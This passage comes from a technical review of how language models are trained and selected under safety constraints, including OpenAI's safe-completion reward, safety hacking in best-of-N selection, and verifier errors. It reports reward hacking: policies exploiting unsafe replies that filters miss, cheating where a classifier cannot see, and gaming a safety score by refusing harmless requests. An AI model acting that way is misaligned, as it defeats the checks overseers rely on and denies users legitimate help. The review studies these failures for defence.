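| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Full answer with borderline detail | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| General answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, so the most dangerous answer never earns the highest reward. But the full answer with borderline detail earns more than the general answer, even though only the general answer fully complies with the policy.

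The rate of exchange between the two scores is h/s, so it depends on the reply's current scores. At h = 1.0 and s = 0.6, a helpfulness gain of about 0.017 offsets a 0.01 drop in safety, compared with a gain of 0.005 at h = 0.5 and s = 1.0.

A limit of c ≤ 0.1 on every reply would rule out the borderline answer, however helpful it was. If the same limit applied to the average cost, the best policy would give the borderline answer a quarter of the time and the general answer otherwise, and the correct multiplier would be 1.25. Under the product, the best policy always gives the borderline answer, for an average cost of 0.4. A developer could make the product stricter by raising s to a power, and in this example any power above about 1.36 makes the general answer score higher. But the published formula doesn't include such a power, and adding one still wouldn't hold the average cost at a chosen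 level.

The product of the two scores imposes a kind of safety limit, but the limit differs from prompt to prompt. A completely helpful reply earns more reward than a completely safe one whenever its safety score is higher than the safe reply's helpfulness score. In the example, the break-even safety score is 0.5. If a bare refusal were the only safe reply available, the break-even score would be 0.1, and a fairly serious violation could earn more reward than the refusal. Indirect helpfulness is therefore essential to the method's safety. If the helpfulness model gives a well-explained refusal 0.7, only replies with a safety score above 0.7 can earn more.

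These trade-offs arise only because s can take intermediate values. If the safety model scored every reply either 0 or 1, the product would reward compliant replies for helpfulness and give the rest nothing. Intermediate values are also useful because they let the policy earn more for a minor violation than for a serious one. But if every reply the policy tries on a prompt has s = 0, they all earn nothing, and the reward doesn't distinguish the least harmful reply from the others. The supervised stage probably helps by ensuring that the policy already produces some safe replies.

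With the product, each reply is scored separately, so very safe replies to some prompts can't offset a harmful reply to another, as they can under Safe RLHF's limit on the average. The product can also select replies where the Pareto front curves inward, which weighted sums miss. If three replies have helpfulness and safety scores of (1.0, 0.1), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.5, 0.5), their products are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.25, so the product selects the third, which no weighted sum would select. Because the reward is a single fixed number for each reply, there is also no multiplier that could oscillate or start at a bad value.

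OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter article on the method, describes the safety part of the reward as a constraint. But in constrained reinforcement learning terms, it is a penalty that grows with the severity of the violation.

### Controlled comparison, and GPT-5 against o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models used a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and differed only in safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways.

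The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies per prompt. A reasoning model graded each reply as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table shows how the results changed with safe-completion training.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
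|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | similar | slightly higher | higher | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | slightly higher | +9 percentage points | higher |
| Malicious | similar | up by more than 1.0 | +10 percentage points | much higher |

The gain on malicious prompts is smaller than it sounds. On the 1–4 scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 3. A model that learns to explain its refusals will therefore gain a point or more without giving any of the requested information. The reward for indirect helpfulness trains this behaviour, so the test partly measures whether training worked as designed.

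A separate grader, which did not see the policy, rated the severity of the unsafe replies. In both pairs, safe-completion training shifted these replies from moderate or high severity towards low or negligible. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts about biological risks, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were of moderate or high severity (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe replies to these prompts. In the controlled pair, safety was the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

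The formula should make failures milder, because it removes all the reward from serious violations but only part of it from minor ones. Some minor violations should therefore remain. The controlled model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra failures were probably low in severity.

People also compared the replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair by their own standards, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

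| Model | Replies rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training reduced the share of replies with the worst safety rating by 33% in the controlled pair, and the share was 50% lower for GPT-5 than for o3. When asked which reply better balanced helping with avoiding harm, reviewers preferred the safe-completion models. Their preference is stronger evidence than the automatic grades because the reviewers did not use the same policy or grading instructions.

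The controlled experiment supports safe-completion training as a whole, but it changed the supervised examples and the reward together, so it can't show how much using the product of the two rewards contributed. Yuan and colleagues also didn't compare the product with a weighted sum or with a multiplier and a limit. They don't name the reinforcement learning algorithm or describe how they trained the two reward models, which makes such a comparison hard for others to run.

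### What OpenAI has published since

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says safe-completion training aims to maximise helpfulness subject to the safety policy's constraints. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, reports largely the same approach to safety.

The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the model's reply nor its actions break the safety policies. For agents, the evaluation covers every action, not only the final answer. A chart plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both. The card's sections on training and model safety give no reward formula, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores. They also state no maximum rate of harm or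 of needless refusals, which Han limited separately.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter rules to users under 18. In a constrained problem, this would mean a lower safety limit d for those users. If the two rewards are multiplied instead, the developer would have to change what the safety model counts as a violation. OpenAI doesn't explain which method it used.

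OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has sections on safe completions. For GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks, according to the card's text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. So OpenAI still uses some refusal boundaries in addition to judging the reply.

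Anthropic described a related approach for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic trained the model towards replies that both complied with the policy and were more helpful, without explicitly combining separate scores.

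## Safety hacking: when both learned models are wrong

A cost limit can't exclude a harmful reply that the cost model scores as safe, and the reward model may rank that reply above every safe one. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) use the term "safety hacking" for when the system returns an unsafe reply that passes the learned safety test. They studied it without training a policy, which makes the mathematics simpler.

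### Selecting a reply instead of training a policy

In best-of-N selection, a fixed model writes N replies and a program returns the one with the highest learned reward. The model's weights never change, so all the optimisation comes from search, and a larger N means stronger optimisation. Wachi and colleagues add a safety filter:

1. The model writes N independent replies to a prompt.
2. A safety model estimates the cost of each reply, and the program discards any reply above the limit d.
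3. The program returns the remaining reply with the highest learned reward, or nothing if no reply remains.

This limit applies to each reply separately, not to the average. LARA, from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead penalizes each reply in proportion to its estimated cost. Under either rule, a harmful reply has an advantage if the cost model underestimates its cost.

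The failure has two stages, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination and amplification. Contamination means the filter accepts some unsafe replies. If 2.5% of the accepted replies are unsafe, choosing one at random gives an unsafe reply 2.5% of the time, however many replies the model writes. Amplification means choosing by reward gives an unsafe reply more often than choosing at random.

### Why the upper tail of the reward matters

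For any reward level t, let T_S(t) be the probability that a single sampled reply is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above t. Let T_U(t) be the same probability for an unsafe reply. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unsafe reply is at least

(1 − T_S(t))^N − (1 − T_S(t) − T_U(t))^N.

The first term is the probability that no safe accepted reply scores above t, and the second is the probability that no accepted reply, safe or unsafe, scores above t. Their difference is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted reply scores above t and no safe one does, in which case the program must return an unsafe reply.

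Suppose each sample has a 1% chance of being an accepted unsafe reply that outscores every possible safe one. If t is the highest reward of any safe accepted reply, T_S(t) is zero and the bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

The general theorem doesn't require unsafe replies to outscore every possible safe one. It says that the probability of returning an unsafe reply approaches 1 if the level t can rise with N in such a way that

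N · T_S(t) → 0 and N · T_U(t) → ∞.

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe replies above the level. The condition means that unsafe accepted replies have the heavier upper tail of reward, so nearly all accepted replies with very high scores are unsafe. For example, if the reward model's errors are normally distributed in both groups but have a larger spread among unsafe replies, the highest-scoring accepted reply will almost always be unsafe once N is large enough. This happens even if unsafe replies are rare and have a lower average reward. If safe replies have the heavier tail, a larger N makes the result safer.

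Low average error does not prevent safety hacking. Suppose a policy gives a safe reply 99.9% of the time and an unsafe one 0.1% of the time. The safety filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe reply slightly higher. Both learned models are then almost perfect on average, but the highest-scoring of 3,000 samples is unsafe about 95% of the time.

### A toy problem

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a case in which 39% of replies were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The true reward was 0.8 for the safe accepted replies and 0.2 for the unsafe ones. The learned reward was the true reward plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe replies and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

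As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. At the largest N, about 3,200 samples are safe and accepted, and their highest learned reward is typically about 1.5. Only about 82 are unsafe and accepted, but their highest learned reward is typically about 2.6.

The result depended on the spread of the errors:

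| Standard deviation of reward errors on unsafe replies | Unsafe selections at N = 8,192 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (same as for safe replies) | 0% |
| 0.6 | 69.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.96% |
| 1.2 | 99.98% |

With equal spreads, unsafe selections disappeared by N = 32, so a large N is not harmful in itself.

### The test on 714 prompts

For the language-model test, Wachi and colleagues took 714 adversarial prompts from public safety benchmarks and had a 7-billion-parameter open model write 256 replies to each. One open safety classifier acted as the filter, and a different one supplied the "true" safety labels. They ranked the accepted replies first with the reward model from Safe RLHF and then with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, keeping the replies, filter decisions and safety labels the same.

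An unsafe selection happens when the filter accepts only unsafe replies, or when it accepts some safe replies but also an unsafe one with a higher reward than all of them. The table separates these two cases. The figures exclude cases where the filter rejected every reply.

| Cause of the unsafe selection | N = 1 | N = 256, Safe RLHF's reward model | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe reply accepted | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
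| Unsafe reply outscored all safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (components are rounded) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Extra samples nearly always included a safe reply. The program often chose an unsafe one instead when it used Safe RLHF's reward model, and less than half as often when it used Skywork. This is probably because Safe RLHF's annotators ranked helpfulness separately from harm, so its reward model learned to favour replies that follow the instruction, even when the instruction is harmful. That design relies on the cost model to catch the harm. Wachi and colleagues confirmed that unsafe replies had a heavier reward tail than safe ones under Safe RLHF's reward model and a lighter one under Skywork, but they did not investigate the cause.

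With a different filter and Safe RLHF's reward model, the share of selected replies that were unsafe rose from 12.1% at the smaller N to 14.8% at the larger N. The filter rejected every reply 14.2% of the time at the smaller N but only 1.3% of the time at the larger N, so the total number of unsafe replies grew proportionally more than their share did.

The increases are real but far smaller than in the toy problem, and we can't tell from 256 samples what would happen at much larger N. The labels also come from a classifier, so some of the "unsafe" selections may be labelling errors. The comparison between reward models is more reliable because both used the same labels.

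### The same filter on a robot

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found a similar problem in simulated robots. A fixed policy proposed N short movement sequences, with N up to 75, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted their safety and progress. In one test, the program chose the sequence with the most predicted progress among those predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that broke a safety constraint rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Part of the increase may come from counting more decisions at larger N, because Khattar and colleagues excluded those where no sequence looked safe.

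They also ran full episodes on 60 tasks, choosing movements by an equally weighted sum of safety and progress. Across three kinds of simulator error, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% at N = 1 to 9.1% at N = 75. With an accurate simulator, it fell to 4.5%. The errors therefore removed most of the safety benefit of searching, but on average searching did not make the robot less safe. It did make the robot less safe on some tasks, such as one group near simulated people, where violations rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75.

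### Staying close to the accepted replies

Wachi and colleagues propose to limit how far selection can move away from the accepted replies. Let π₀ be the distribution obtained by picking an accepted reply at random, and π the distribution after selection. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average of (π/π₀)² over replies drawn from π₀, minus 1.

If κ is the unsafe share under π₀, they prove that the unsafe share under π differs from κ by at most

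√(χ² · κ(1 − κ)).

This bound doesn't depend on N or on the reward model. With κ = 2.5% and χ² = 1, the unsafe share is at most 18%. Plain selection from N accepted replies has a χ² of about N/2. For N = 256 that is 127, and the bound no longer limits the unsafe share. The KL divergence of the same selection is only about 4.5, because KL grows with the logarithm of N.

Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, first clips the rewards to a fixed range. It then picks each accepted reply with a probability proportional to

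max(0, (clipped reward − k) / β),

where the program chooses k so that the weights average 1. Suppose three accepted replies have rewards of 1, 2 and 4. With β = 1, their probabilities are 0%, 17% and 83%. With β = 4, they are 22%, 31% and 47%. In general, χ² is at most the width of the reward range divided by β.

In the toy problem with β = 1, between 1.5% and 2.4% of selections were unsafe at every N. The theorem guaranteed only a rate below 34%, so the low rate is due more to the particular rewards than to the guarantee. With β = 0.02, which is close to plain selection, the rate at N = 8,192 was 15.2%.

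The method can't detect unsafe replies that the filter has accepted, and it can do worse than plain selection. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for plain selection. Skywork's top-scoring reply was usually safe, so spreading probability over lower-scoring replies made an unsafe reply more likely. The method is therefore a precaution for developers who don't know which group has the heavier tail. They could also have people label the highest-scoring accepted replies before increasing N.

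*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward when a reply looks unlike the model's usual ones. This could lower the scores of strange unsafe replies, but it wouldn't help with harmful replies that look ordinary.

### Correlated proxies

The same divergence appears in earlier work on policy training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys until the trained cars blocked the motorway entrances. Traffic on the motorway then moved faster, but the cars stuck behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

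Let q be the correlation, and measure each gain over the starting policy in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/q) · (proxy gain − √((1 − q²) · χ²)),

where χ² now compares the occupancy measures of the new and starting policies. With q = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 1. If the same proxy gain required χ² = 16, the bound would be −0.5, so the true reward could have fallen.

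They then trained policies with a penalty on either KL or chi-squared divergence. The table shows the true reward for a chat model, with a larger reward model used in place of the true reward, and for a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward put too much weight on the price of insulin.

| Training | Chat model | Insulin controller (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
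| Proxy without a penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy measure | same as on actions | −47.6 |

For the chat model, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs. Having the penalty cover the states the policy reached mattered more for the insulin controller, because small changes in dosing added up to very unhealthy blood sugar levels, and penalties on individual actions did not prevent this. These results use the best weight for each type of penalty, and finding that weight requires some access to the true reward.

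Laidlaw and colleagues say that constrained training only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. Their theorem also applies to a cost model, though they did not test one. Suppose estimated and true harm have a correlation of 0.9 on the starting model's replies, and training lowers the estimated cost by one standard deviation. If the trained model's χ² divergence from the starting model is 1, true harm must fall by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the theorem does not rule out an increase in harm.

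### Whether training has the same problem

Wachi and colleagues did not train any policies, and their theorem assumes independent samples from a fixed model. They suggest that methods that steer generation towards high scores may amplify filter errors more, but they did not test this.

Two results suggest that a similar effect would occur in training. Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. The best policy under a KL penalty also favours high-reward replies, because it weights each reply's probability by exp(r/β). Applying this formula to the accepted replies in the toy problem gives an unsafe share of 2.2% at β = 1, 5.0% at β = 0.5 and 83% at β = 0.25. Weakening the KL penalty thus has much the same effect as increasing N.

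Training with a multiplier would not correct this, because harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe keep the estimated average cost low and so don't raise λ. Training can also teach a policy to reuse a successful trick on other prompts, whereas selection has to find it again for each prompt. But developers can collect new labels and retrain the cost model between rounds, as Dai and colleagues did for Safe RLHF.

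The closest experiment is in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which penalised a kind of cheating whenever a classifier flagged it. The classifier could detect the cheating only in some situations, and the trained policies cheated at a high rate in the others. One would expect a similar result when a policy exploits a cost model, although the classifier's blind spot was deliberate and the experiment concerned cheating on tasks, not harmful replies.

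Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed training with a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let h be the wrong share of the accepted answers. Let s_W, s_R and s_N be the directions in the network's weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of wrong accepted, right and rejected answers. Under idealised gradient training, h grows exactly when

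(s_W − s_R) · (s_R − s_N) + h · ‖s_W − s_R‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if training the policy to prefer right answers over rejected ones also makes it favour wrong accepted answers over right ones. The second term is never negative and increases with h, so exploitation can reinforce itself. In a simple simulation, accuracy rose when h started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%. In a language-model test designed to encourage cheating, the checker accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Right and wrong accepted answers earned the same reward in this test, so amplification can occur without a heavier reward tail.

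*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which exploitation depended on whether the policy could find the error. When the word "python" triggered false acceptances, the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Training did not reinforce a false acceptance that worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage.

A policy can also exploit a safety score by refusing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a policy trained only on a safety model's verdict may learn to refuse everything. The report therefore includes helpfulness in the reward as well. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists refusing harmless requests, inventing visual evidence and giving template replies as the main forms of hacking on safety questions about images.

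There is little evidence from actual constrained training of language models. Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 replies from each policy and had people check the ones that each of two cost models accepted. If training had exploited a cost model, that model should miss more harm in replies from the policy trained with it than in replies from other policies.

| Policy that wrote the replies | Unsafe share of replies accepted by the CS-RLHF cost model | Unsafe share of replies accepted by the Safe RLHF cost model |
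|---|---|---|
| CS-RLHF | 56 of 898 (6.2%) | 13 of 230 (5.7%) |
| Safe RLHF | 72 of 786 (9.2%) | 8 of 94 (8.5%) |

Both cost models, including the one used to train the CS-RLHF policy, accepted a smaller share of unsafe replies from that policy. This suggests that the policy was simply safer, and gives no clear sign of exploitation. But the check took place only after training, and the counts for the Safe RLHF cost model are small. Han's finding that a harm scorer's bias changed as the policy changed is a reason to repeat such checks during training.

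Those checks need labels from outside the training process. Moya and colleagues prove that no number of verdicts from a checker can show whether some of the answers it accepted are wrong. In their language-model test, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 95.2% when they corrected training with true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers.
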